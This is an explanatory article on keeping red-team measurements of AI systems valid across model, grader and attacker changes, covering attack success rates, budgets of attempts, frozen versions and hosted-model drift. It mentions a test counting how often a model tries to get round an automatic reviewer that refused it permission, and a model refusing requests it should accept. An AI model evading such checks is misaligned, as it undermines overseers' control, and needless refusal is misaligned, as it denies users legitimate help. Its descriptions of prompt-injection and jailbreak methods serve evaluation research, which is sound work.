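# How red-team evaluations of AI systems stay valid when the tested model is updated

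## What can change during a red-team evaluation?

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. In the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, with teams that played the intruder against classified systems. The practice spread quickly among AI developers after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within a year the hacker conference DEF CON hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

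A 2023 US executive order defined AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and together with the system's developers (quoted in Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, 2024). Testers typically receive a description of what the system must not do, then try one approach after another to make it do that. The testers may be subject experts, crowd workers, conference visitors or other language models.

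### The target, the grader and the attack success rate

The target is the whole system the attackers face. It includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the settings, the tools the model can call, and any filters that screen inputs and outputs. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the target's response to a prompt P as L(P; φ), where φ collects the system prompt, the sampling settings, the limit on answer length and the rest of the configuration. A change in φ can change the response even if the weights stay the same. Removing filters also changes the target. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the tests for disallowed content ran on the model without the surrounding safeguards, so they tested a less protected system than the one people use.

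The grader decides whether each attack succeeded. It may be a person, a program that searches the response for certain strings, or a language model with written instructions and a pass mark. A public competition run by the testing company Gray Swan AI combined a program with a language model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants attacked 13 models working as agents by planting instructions in material the agents would read, such as emails or code. An attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final answer to the user. The program checked the action. The language model scored the final answer from 0 to 10 on each criterion, and the attack passed only if every score was above 7. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both checks.

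The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the grader counts as successful. The competition recorded 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%, with individual models ranging from 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). The rate depends on which attempts are included. Participants could look at the agent's response first and request a grade only if they thought they had succeeded. They requested grades for 67,634 attempts, and the success rate among those was 12.8%.

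Attack success rates are comparable only if they measure the same thing. Many evaluations count attack goals instead of attempts, and treat a goal as met if any one of several attempts reaches it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an attack success rate of 8.5% on a benchmark built from Gray Swan's competitions. This is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a rate of 8.5% in the contest, but for single attempts. If 8.5% of single attempts against a model succeeded, each independent of the others, at least one in 15 would succeed about 74% of the time.

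### Proving a failure and measuring a rate

Testers put red teaming to two uses, and a change halfway through damages one of them much more than the other.

One use of red teaming is to find failures. A transcript in which the target does something forbidden proves that this version, in this configuration, could fail in this way. Chouldechova and colleagues describe red teaming of this sort as an "existence proof". If the developers later change the model, the finding may become obsolete, but it remains true of the version tested. Doubts about the grader also matter little, since a person can reread the transcript and settle them. Finding no failures proves much less. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in a 2025 article drawing on a workshop with people from academia, government and industry that red teaming can reveal weaknesses but cannot show that there are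 none. It recommended treating the results as a "snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions", and warned that people often take them for an assurance of safety.

Testers also use red-team evaluations to measure how often attacks succeed, usually to compare one model with another or with its predecessor. The rate they calculate estimates the chance that a given kind of attack succeeds against a given target, which statisticians call the estimand. If the target changes during the test, there are two estimands, and a single rate describes neither. For example, if 20% of 500 attempts succeed before an update and 5% of 500 succeed after it, the overall rate is 12.5%. The transcripts of the 125 successful attacks are still proof of failures, provided that somebody recorded which version produced each one.

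### Four things that move

CSET lists three reasons why red-team results may differ over time: developers change the model, they improve its guardrails, or the red team has different members. The first two change the target, and the third changes the attackers. The grader and the set of attacks can also change.

A model can change while its name stays the same. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI released a new GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, while users of its coding tool Codex kept the July version. The company distinguishes the two by month of release, so a test report that says only "GPT-5.6 Sol" does not identify which one the testers attacked. Safeguards can change within days. Anthropic (2026) dated one of its system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, 9 June 2026. The changelog for 11 June records that the company had since updated the behaviour of one set of safeguards.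 The tested system can also change while its weights stay fixed. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that a provider can serve the same version with a different system prompt, sampling setting or limit on answer length.

Three parts of the grader can change separately: the grading model, the rubric it follows and the threshold for success. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) replaced one release of a grading model (Mistral-Small 3.1) with the next (3.2) and kept the prompts and threshold the same. The new release gave a single score to 93% of the items, and 59% of the selection changed when the researchers picked the top 30%. The items were research proposals, not attacks, so the figures do not apply to red teaming. They do show that a routine upgrade can ruin a grader without causing any visible error, since the new model still wrote a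 specific justification for each proposal before giving almost all of them the same mark. *Who Drifted* (2026) imitated a silent change of scoring policy by giving the same grading model a stricter prompt. The organisers of the Gray Swan competition based their threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on the new data. Raising it by one point would have turned an attack with a lowest score of 8 from a success into a failure, even though the agent's behaviour was the same.

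Attackers can learn during an evaluation. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) measured this with an automated attacker, a model trained with rewards for successful attacks. In each of three runs, the attacker received 24 updates while the target, also in training, received 12. The median success rate rose from 4.2% over the first three attacker updates to 40.1% over the last three. Someone who saw only those two figures might conclude that the target had become much weaker. The averages over whole runs, which were between 17.3% and 33.5%, don't show the rise.

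Attackers can improve even when the target model stays the same. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that attacks most similar to a success from the previous iteration succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often than attacks most similar to a failure. This gap, measured over iterations 2 to 12, was the same whether or not the target was being updated. Human teams improve in other ways. *RedTWIZ* (2025) reports that one team in Amazon's Nova AI Challenge went from four attack strategies to seven between the first and second tournaments.

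It is less clear how much learning matters when the attackers are a large, changing group. Dziemian and colleagues found that the ratio of successes to attempts stayed roughly constant through their competition, even though participants could adapt a strategy that had worked on one model to another. But participants moved freely between models and scenarios, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Individual attackers could therefore have improved even though the overall ratio stayed steady.

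Evaluators also change the set of attacks, usually for a good reason. When almost every attack in a set fails, the set no longer distinguishes one model from another. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired two sets of prompt-injection tests that recent models had saturated. Anthropic revised its tests on tracking and surveillance for Sonnet 5 to reflect new threats, and Gray Swan plans new scenarios for each edition of its competition. These changes break the series, so results from before and after a change are not directly comparable.

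Even a small revision to a test can make it hard to tell why a model's score changed. One of OpenAI's tests for Astra, which measures obedience to restrictions and involves no attacker, counts how often a model tries to get round an automatic reviewer that has just refused it permission. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of trials in the original test and 7.3% after OpenAI "slightly updated" the test in September 2026. The difference may be due to the revision, to chance, or to a later version of GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models can come from later versions of them. OpenAI also cautions that policies, graders and datasets change, and that readers should generally not compare scores across its system cards directly.

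### One update, two explanations

In an invented example, a red-team engagement (one evaluation, from its first attack to its final report) has two rounds. In round 1, the attackers make 1,000 attempts and the grader counts 135 as successful. The developers then update the model. In the same week, the testers update the grader because they have found mistakes in its verdicts. In round 2, the attackers make another 1,000 attempts and the grader counts 89 as successful.

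| | Target | Grader | Attempts | Graded successful | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | old version | old version | 1,000 | 135 | 13.5% |
| Round 2 | new version | new version | 1,000 | 89 | 8.9% |

The attack success rate fell by 4.6 percentage points, about a third of its starting value. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points if the attempts are independent. But the two totals are not enough to show that the update stopped one attack in three. They would be the same if the update had done nothing and the new grader had rejected a third of the attacks that the old grader would have counted as successful. They would also be the same if the update had made the model more vulnerable and the new grader had rejected even more. The attackers had also already had a full round of practice, which could have raised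 the rate and hidden part of a real improvement.

### Holding things still

Testers can keep some parts of an evaluation fixed. They commonly call this freezing, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* counts a model as frozen if it is a dated snapshot from a vendor or has fixed open weights. *TenetBench* (2026), a test of models against professional codes of ethics, treats a grader as the combination of a model, a prompt template and a list of fields to fill in, and freezes all three. The drawback is that a mistake in the frozen prompt stays there until the end of the campaign. Zhang and Yang pinned their grading models to exact revisions of the weights and also fixed the sampling settings.

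"Frozen version" and "per-round grader freezing" also describe what testers do. A frozen version is a target whose every component is fixed and on record for a stated period. Per-round grader freezing means that testers change the grader only between rounds. Neither term names a settled standard, and red teaming has few such standards. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues found no consensus on its scope, structure or criteria, although their proposed questions for testers begin with which version of the model is under test and which guardrails are in place. Two years later, in the DEF CON poster *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, Ji and Shea-Blymyer still described testing practices and reporting as inconsistent.

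Evaluation designs differ in what they keep fixed. Testers can freeze the target and keep checking that it has not changed. They can freeze the grader for each round, then have the old and new graders score the same stored transcripts when the round ends. To judge an update, they can replay attacks that worked on the old version, or have the same attackers test both versions during the same period. If developers will not stop patching, testers can record which patch was in force at each attack. Each of these designs, including freezing, depends on conditions that sometimes fail. For example, Li (2026) found in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* that an unchanged grader still made different mistakes on different versions of the systems it graded.

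## When can two attack success rates be compared?

In the invented engagement, the attack success rate fell from 13.5% to 8.9%. Those figures accurately describe 2,000 graded attempts, but the testers want to know whether attackers in general will succeed less often against the new version than against the old one. Chouldechova and colleagues explain when attack success rates can support such a conclusion. Their examples are jailbreaks, which try to make a model comply with a request it should refuse, but most of the argument also applies to other attacks.

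### The quantity behind the rate

The argument starts with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive after three years, compared with 65% of those on a new one. The higher survival rate on the new treatment describes only the people in the trial. Inferring that the treatment would save more patients elsewhere requires at least a significance test. Calling it superior is a stronger claim still, because it assumes that three-year survival is the right measure and ignores side effects and cost.

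Updates to AI systems can have side effects too. In Anthropic's tests of cyber-related requests to its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more requests that it should have accepted. Whether Sonnet 5 is better overall depends on how much the extra refusals matter.

To pin down what a rate is evidence of, Chouldechova and colleagues define a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

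- The success criteria, s, give an ideal verdict on each response: 1 if it counts as a failure of the target, 0 if not. An expert who applied the developer's written policy would come close to s.
- The goal distribution, D, is the whole population of harmful requests that the testers care about, with the frequency of each.
- The conditions, C, cover what the attackers know, what access and resources they have, and what they may do.

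A rule for combining attempts completes the definition. A goal might count as met only if a single permitted attempt succeeds, or if any one of fifty does. With one attempt per goal, the estimand is

α = Pr[s(L(P); P) = 1], with P drawn from D,

which is the probability that the target L fails on a goal P picked at random from the population. Testers cannot observe α. They use a finite list of goals in place of D and a grader in place of s, carry out the attacks under C, and calculate a success rate. That rate is their estimate of α.

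Two attack success rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that it must make sense to compare the quantities the rates are meant to estimate (their estimands). A trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one would fail this requirement, however many patients took part. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate must actually measure its estimand. A published set of jailbreak requests failed this second requirement. It included ten requests on political activities, and the study that used them reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in that category. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests against OpenAI's usage policy and found that complying would clearly violate the policy in one case, arguably violate it in seven, and be harmless in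 the other two.

Confidence intervals and significance tests don't help meet either requirement, because they only account for chance. Precise measurement also can't make up for a bad definition of failure. For example, a tester could define failure as any response containing the word "hibiscus" and measure how often it occurs perfectly, without learning anything about safety.

### More attempts, higher rates

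Comparisons most often breach coherence when the two rates are based on different numbers of attempts. If one attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, then K independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that succeeds on only 1% of attempts therefore has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

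Huang and colleagues (2023) reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack on the model Llama 2 13B Chat, against 0.31 for an established attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two figures estimate different things. For their own attack, Huang and colleagues drew 8 responses to each request under each of 49 sampling configurations, or 392 per request, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the grader. For the established attack, they generated one response per request. So 0.89 is roughly the chance of at least one success in 392 responses, and 0.31 is the chance of success in one. Huang and colleagues' attack may still be better, but these figures cannot show that. A fairer test would also have drawn 392 responses per request for the established attack.

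Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment with 49 responses from every configuration, to separate the effect of the configurations from the effect of the extra attempts. The success rate of single responses stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words). But the chance of at least one success in 49 responses increased with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from practically no chance of success to a small chance per attempt, which becomes considerable over 49 attempts.

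Repetition alone can therefore look like a powerful attack. When the researchers sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, 83% succeeded at least once. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 attack methods reached 88%, also with about 50 attempts, and many others stayed below 60%. The comparison is loose because the graders differed. The 83% also overstates the danger, since the 160 requests include the ten political ones, and 31% of the set had succeeded in the original study at the first attempt with no attack. Llama 2 dates from 2023, but the arithmetic of repeated attempts applies to any model.

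Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test with 50 harmful requests, 100 responses to each and an ordinary temperature of 0.8. A check for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successful at least once. A language model that checked for specific and convincing answers counted half of them, and one researcher's informal reading put the share at about 42%. More responses also give a grader more chances to make a mistake. The researchers calculated that if a grader wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, independently each time, an attacker who makes 50 attempts per goal and never succeeds will appear to succeed on about 39.5% of the goals.

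The formula holds for one goal at a time. If testers apply it to the average success rate of a set of goals, the result is too high whenever some goals are harder than others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. For p = 0.047, the formula would give 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and hardly ever in others. For the same reason, the 74% calculated earlier for 15 independent attempts at 8.5% is an upper limit, which a model would reach only if every scenario were equally hard.

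Because goals differ in this way, the ranking of two versions of a target can reverse as the budget grows. Suppose an old version fails 2% of the time on every goal, while a new version always fails on 5% of the goals and never on the rest. On a single attempt, the new version has the higher attack success rate, 5% against 2%. With 50 attempts per goal, the old version reaches 64% and the new one is still at 5%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a real reversal between two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, where the attack that did worse on one attempt did better at 15.

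Feng and colleagues also estimate success rates at budgets too large to test. They assume that the goals' chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals still unmet after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−a), where a is small if many goals have chances close to zero. From 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 points for a simpler method. The fitted curve applies only to one combination of attacker, target and grader, so testers would need to refit it for each version of the target.

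### What must stay equal between versions

Testers can attribute a difference between the two versions' attack success rates to the update only if the rest of the threat model stayed the same and the measurement erred in the same way both times. These conditions require testers to hold six things equal. The right-hand column of the table below draws largely on the minimum record that Nguyen and colleagues propose.

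| What must stay equal | What to record in each round |
|---|---|
| Goals | The full list with its wording and source, and every goal added or removed |
| Attempt budget | Attempts per goal, stopping rule, failed calls and retries, and the rule that turns attempts into a verdict on a goal |
| Attacker skill and access | Who or which model attacked, with what settings, and how much of the target's workings it could see |
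| Decoding settings | Temperature and other sampling settings, limit on answer length, reasoning on or off |
| Success criteria | The written definition of success and the threshold |
| Grader error | The grader's version and instructions, and its mistakes on a sample of each version's responses that people have labelled |

Records matter because testers can seldom fix a faulty comparison later. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because the logs from earlier studies were not detailed enough to re-analyze.

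**Goals.** For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed from a jailbreak test every request that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. Such filtering changes the success rate even when the model stays the same. If attackers reach 50 of 1,000 goals and the testers then drop 500 that nobody reached, the rate doubles from 5% to 10%. A category can also keep its name while its prompts change. With GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged its "harassment" tests into "hate", so the hate scores in earlier reports cover a different set of prompts.

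Even with a fixed list of goals, the mix affects how large an improvement looks. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, attacked four generations of Google's Gemma models with the same automated process, grader and settings. From Gemma 3 to Gemma 4, the overall success rate fell from 33.7% to 12.3%. For cybercrime goals it fell from 83.3% to 1.9%, but for misinformation only from 79.6% to 52.8%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a fixed list can also lose all its value if the developers train the new version on it, because the second result then no longer measures the same thing, even though the procedure is identical.

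**Attempt budget.** Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives benchmark results for two successive OpenAI models. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, so the new model was only slightly harder to attack. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. Comparing that figure with GPT-5.5's 20.8% would wrongly suggest an 85% reduction. The number of attempts can also change during an engagement if attackers work fixed hours and the new version answers more slowly, because they then make fewer attempts against it.

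How attackers organise their attempts also matters. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, the first attack had a success rate of 64% and the second had 32%. When the researchers allowed both attacks at most five responses per goal and cut the first from five parallel searches to one, the first attack's rate fell to 16% and the second's rose to 66%. Because they made both changes at once, the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

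**Attacker skill and access.** Attackers given the same number of attempts can still differ in skill and access. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. With the same number of queries to the target, it succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI has used increasingly strong forerunners of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.2, and it also uses GPT-Red in evaluation. If testers use the latest attacker for each release, a constant success rate may hide real progress in the targets. If they keep an attacker that the new version trained against, some of the fall in success rate may come from familiarity with that attacker. Human attackers who learn between rounds create a similar problem, as does unequal access. GPT-Red sometimes saw the target's full record of its work and the probabilities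 behind its words, and an attacker that saw these for only one version would have an advantage against that version.

The attacker's settings also need to stay the same between rounds. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested nine configurations of one attack on Mistral-7B. The best had a success rate of 69%, and the average was about 40%. If testers report the best configuration in round 1 and a default one in round 2, the success rate can fall sharply even if the model hasn't been updated.

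An unchanged attacker may succeed less often against a new version of a model because that version is more capable, even without any new safety training. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacking and target models. Success dropped sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, although four early Llama models were more robust than their scores predicted. The old and new success rates can still be compared, and the improvement is real against attackers of that strength. The improvement may shrink or vanish against stronger attackers, which is a serious limitation if attackers outside the laboratory are also upgrading their models.

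**Decoding settings.** The same prompt can draw a refusal on one run and compliance on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports an average flip rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. Switching a model's reasoning on or off can also change the result. When OpenAI compared Claude models with its own, it found one jailbreak scenario in which the Claude models resisted better with reasoning disabled. Hardware may also matter. Chouldechova and colleagues sometimes got different responses from settings that should always have given the same one. They suspect the number format or the way their software split the model across several processors.

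An update may include changes to settings, filters or other safeguards. VentureBeat reported that in one environment in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. If testers attacked an old version without such safeguards and a new one with them, they could not attribute the difference to the model. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of the security of AI-written code, objects that an earlier comparison of nine AI platforms over three versions measured the components around the models as well as the models. To attribute a difference to the new weights, testers have to hold everything else in the target fixed. If they only want to know whether the release as a whole is harder to attack, the safeguards can change too, but they should report the change.

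Two attack success rates can be compared only if they use the same criterion for success. The first version of Mitra's paper counted every response that was not a refusal as a successful attack. The revised version from November 2026 counts only responses that the grader also labels harmful, and its rates are two to three times lower. Attacks succeeded more often on Gemma 3 than on Gemma 2 by both criteria, with 68.7% against 45.5% by the old one and 33.7% against 19.0% by the new one. But someone who took Gemma 2's rate from the first version and Gemma 3's from the second would see a fall from 45.5% to 33.7% and wrongly conclude that the newer model was safer.

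**Grader error.** An unchanged grader can err differently on different versions of a model, as Li found, so two equally vulnerable versions can get different attack success rates. When GPT-5.2 Instant scored below GPT-5.1 Instant on OpenAI's jailbreak test, the company investigated and found that some of the errors were the grader's. The rest appeared to be a real regression.

Even with all six held equal, two rates can differ by chance. If both versions face the same prompts, testers can compare the results prompt by prompt. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.5 Instant and its predecessor with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the prompts on which the two versions received different verdicts. For automated attackers, testers also need to repeat the whole attack process, because many attempts within one run may all depend on the path the search took. Mitra ran the process three times per generation.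 Gemma 3's rate was above Gemma 2's in every run, but six results can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so Mitra's permutation test could not give a p-value below 0.10. Mitra therefore calls the pattern directional.

### Where the argument does not apply

Two attack success rates can sometimes be compared even if testers used different procedures to measure them. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where testers need one definition of toxicity but different prompts in English and French. Similarly, if an updated model accepts images and the old version did not, testers may have to attack it in new ways to measure the same risk. They then have to argue that both procedures measure the same estimand, which is harder than showing that nothing changed.

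The argument is explicitly limited to red teaming that produces rates for comparison. A team looking for examples of failure, particularly new kinds, has no estimand to hold constant, so it can change its goals, attackers and methods whenever a new idea looks promising. It still needs a clear definition of failure to decide whether each response is one. But if it finds 30 failures before an update and 10 after it, those counts are not evidence that the update made the target safer.

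## How is a version frozen for testing, and how do testers check that it stayed frozen?

An attack success rate describes a single target only if the target stayed the same throughout the test. Testers who run a model on their own machines can make sure of this by storing its files and comparing their hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. But most commercial models run on a provider's servers, where the provider decides what answers each request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, contrast this with ordinary software security, where a vulnerability report lists the affected releases and a firmware audit gives the hash of the file. A hosted model's name only directs requests to a service, and the provider can change almost any part of that service without changing the name.

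### The protocol step by step

A frozen-version test has five steps.

1. List every component that could affect the result. Besides the weights, system prompts, settings, tools and filters, Ristea and Mavroudis count retrieval components (which fetch documents for the model to read), serving software, hardware and the routing that picks a machine for each request. The research group TAIRC, in *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, adds the system's memory, the user's role and the language. If the provider won't disclose a component, the testers record that as a limitation and do not assume that it stayed the same.

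2. Choose a dated snapshot and set every option explicitly, because an option left blank takes the provider's default. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, had four language models attack a deliberately vulnerable server 100 times each, and meant to run all of them at a temperature of 0.3. The program sent no temperature to Anthropic, so Claude Sonnet 4 ran at the default of 1.0. Erdem discovered this in a later audit of the code, too late for a fair comparison between Claude's consistency and that of the others.

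3. Agree on a test window and a rule for emergency fixes. A developer who learns of a serious flaw can't leave users exposed for two weeks because a test is running. The simplest solution is a separate copy for the testers, which the developer leaves alone while patching the public service. If there is no separate copy, the developer tells the testers exactly when the fix went in, and the round ends there. The TAIRC article also recommends naming in advance the conditions for halting a test and the person with authority to halt it.

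4. Log the time, the served model name, any configuration code and any error message with each response. During Erdem's experiment, 91 of 1,135 calls to Claude returned an overload error, which cut short 39 of the 100 runs. An early draft of the paper counted these errors as refusals. In a red-team evaluation, the same mistake would lower the attack success rate, since every overloaded server would look like a successful defence.

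5. Stop the test or split the data if anything changes. Attempts from before and after the change go into separate rates. If the testers know only that the change happened between two checks, the attempts made between those checks belong to neither rate. Testers who check once a day may therefore have to set aside a day's work, and those who check hourly only an hour's.

### Three conditions

The first condition is that the model being tested is the one named. This condition fails most visibly when a company other than the developer hosts the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the outputs of 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which programs send requests) for four Llama models with outputs from the weights Meta had published. In the summer of 2024, 11 endpoints gave detectably different outputs. Some differed more from Meta's weights than a completely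 different model would have.

The developer's own dated snapshots are a safer choice, but testers can't be certain that they stay fixed. OpenAI returns a code with each response, called the system fingerprint, which is meant to identify the configuration that produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes over two months for six model names and concluded that none of the names, including the dated snapshots, pointed to a stable enough configuration. Yet Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored the outputs of 19 OpenAI endpoints for *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* and found no lasting change in any of them. The two studies covered different periods and may not contradict each other. A provider can also change the code by moving a model to new machines or software, with little or no effect on what the model writes. A changed fingerprint is therefore a reason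 to check the target's behaviour, but only weak evidence that the behaviour has changed.

The second condition is that the target behaves the same way throughout the testing window. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so a red team testing it that week could have tested two or three different models without knowing it. The risk grows over longer periods. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) found that a model called under the same identifier a year later had a significantly different pattern of bias.

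The third condition is that the developer does not train on the testers' attacks during the window. A developer that hosts the testing can easily breach this condition, because every attack passes through its servers. Even if the model's weights are fixed, the developer could retrain another component, such as an input filter, on the attacks overnight. The success rate could then fall just because the filter had learned these particular attacks. Outsiders can hardly check this condition, so the agreement with the developer has to include it.

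### An example with 13 targets

The organisers of Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena applied parts of this protocol to many models at once. In the contest, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts. It began with a trial wave of four scenarios, which Dziemian and colleagues left out of the reported results. Two main waves with 37 scenarios followed over two weeks.

Several choices made the 13 targets more comparable. The organisers asked vendors to switch off any filters that normally screen requests. They also disabled the models' step-by-step reasoning, except for Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each participant saw the models under invented names, assigned at random and listed alphabetically. The first model on the list was the default, so the random names also spread the attention given to the default evenly across the models. Most models faced between 130 and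 160 different attackers.

The comparison still had gaps. GPT-5.1 joined only for the second wave, so its rate covers fewer scenarios than GPT-5's and comes from a time when participants had already practised. Three models could not process images and therefore missed the eight scenarios in which an agent operates a computer screen. Some models had much different rates on those scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attack success rate was 16.2% on them, nearly twice its rate in the scenarios where agents called other tools.

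The steady ratio of successes to attempts that Dziemian and colleagues reported comes from a plot of each model's cumulative successes against its attempts. The lines were roughly straight, as they would be if the model, the attackers' skill and their choice of scenarios all stayed the same. If a vendor had sharply hardened a model halfway through, its line would probably have bent.

But a straight line can also come from changes that cancel out. If a vendor strengthened a model about as fast as attackers improved, the success rate would hardly change. Small changes are also hard to see in a running total. Of roughly 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, about 60 (0.5%) succeeded. If the model had become a quarter less vulnerable at the midpoint, we would expect about 34 successes in the first half and 26 in the second, but chance often produces a gap that large even when nothing has changed.

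The lines were not perfectly straight either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, SecAlign 70B and Qwen3 VL 235B became easier to break between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. The researchers suggest that participants had found effective strategies and reused them. They link sharp bends for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 to the discovery of attack templates that worked on many models. SecAlign's line also went flat temporarily because of server problems. The log needs to include errors because a broken server looks the same on this kind of plot as a model that has suddenly become secure.

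Rerunning attacks that once succeeded does not show for certain whether a model has changed. When the organisers later reran 2,679 successful attacks, mainly to see whether they worked on other models, many failed even on the model they had originally worked on. For the Claude and GPT families, at least half worked again. A failed rerun may mean that the model has changed, or that the attack only ever worked some of the time and happened to succeed in the competition, where each attack was tried only once.

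### Why fixed weights can give varying outputs

Some variation is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is the temperature. It then draws a token at random, except that at a temperature of zero the highest-scoring token should always win.

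In practice, a hosted model's outputs vary even at a temperature of zero. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch slightly affects the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different processors. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025, the probabilities of the possible first tokens fluctuated around steady averages. These differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response depends on that choice. Anthropic warns in its documentation, which Erdem quotes, that results are not fully deterministic at a temperature of zero.

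Serving faults can cause much larger differences. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded Claude's responses in August and early September 2025 while the model names stayed the same.

The first bug appeared on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers misrouted many more, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. On Amazon's cloud platform, the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%.

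The second bug came from a misconfiguration of some of the company's servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third was the hardest to trace. In December 2024, Anthropic found that one type of server sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates code for the processors. An operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model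 configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed all this because, the company says, they were too noisy and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports conflicted because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, and the company did not open an investigation until late August.

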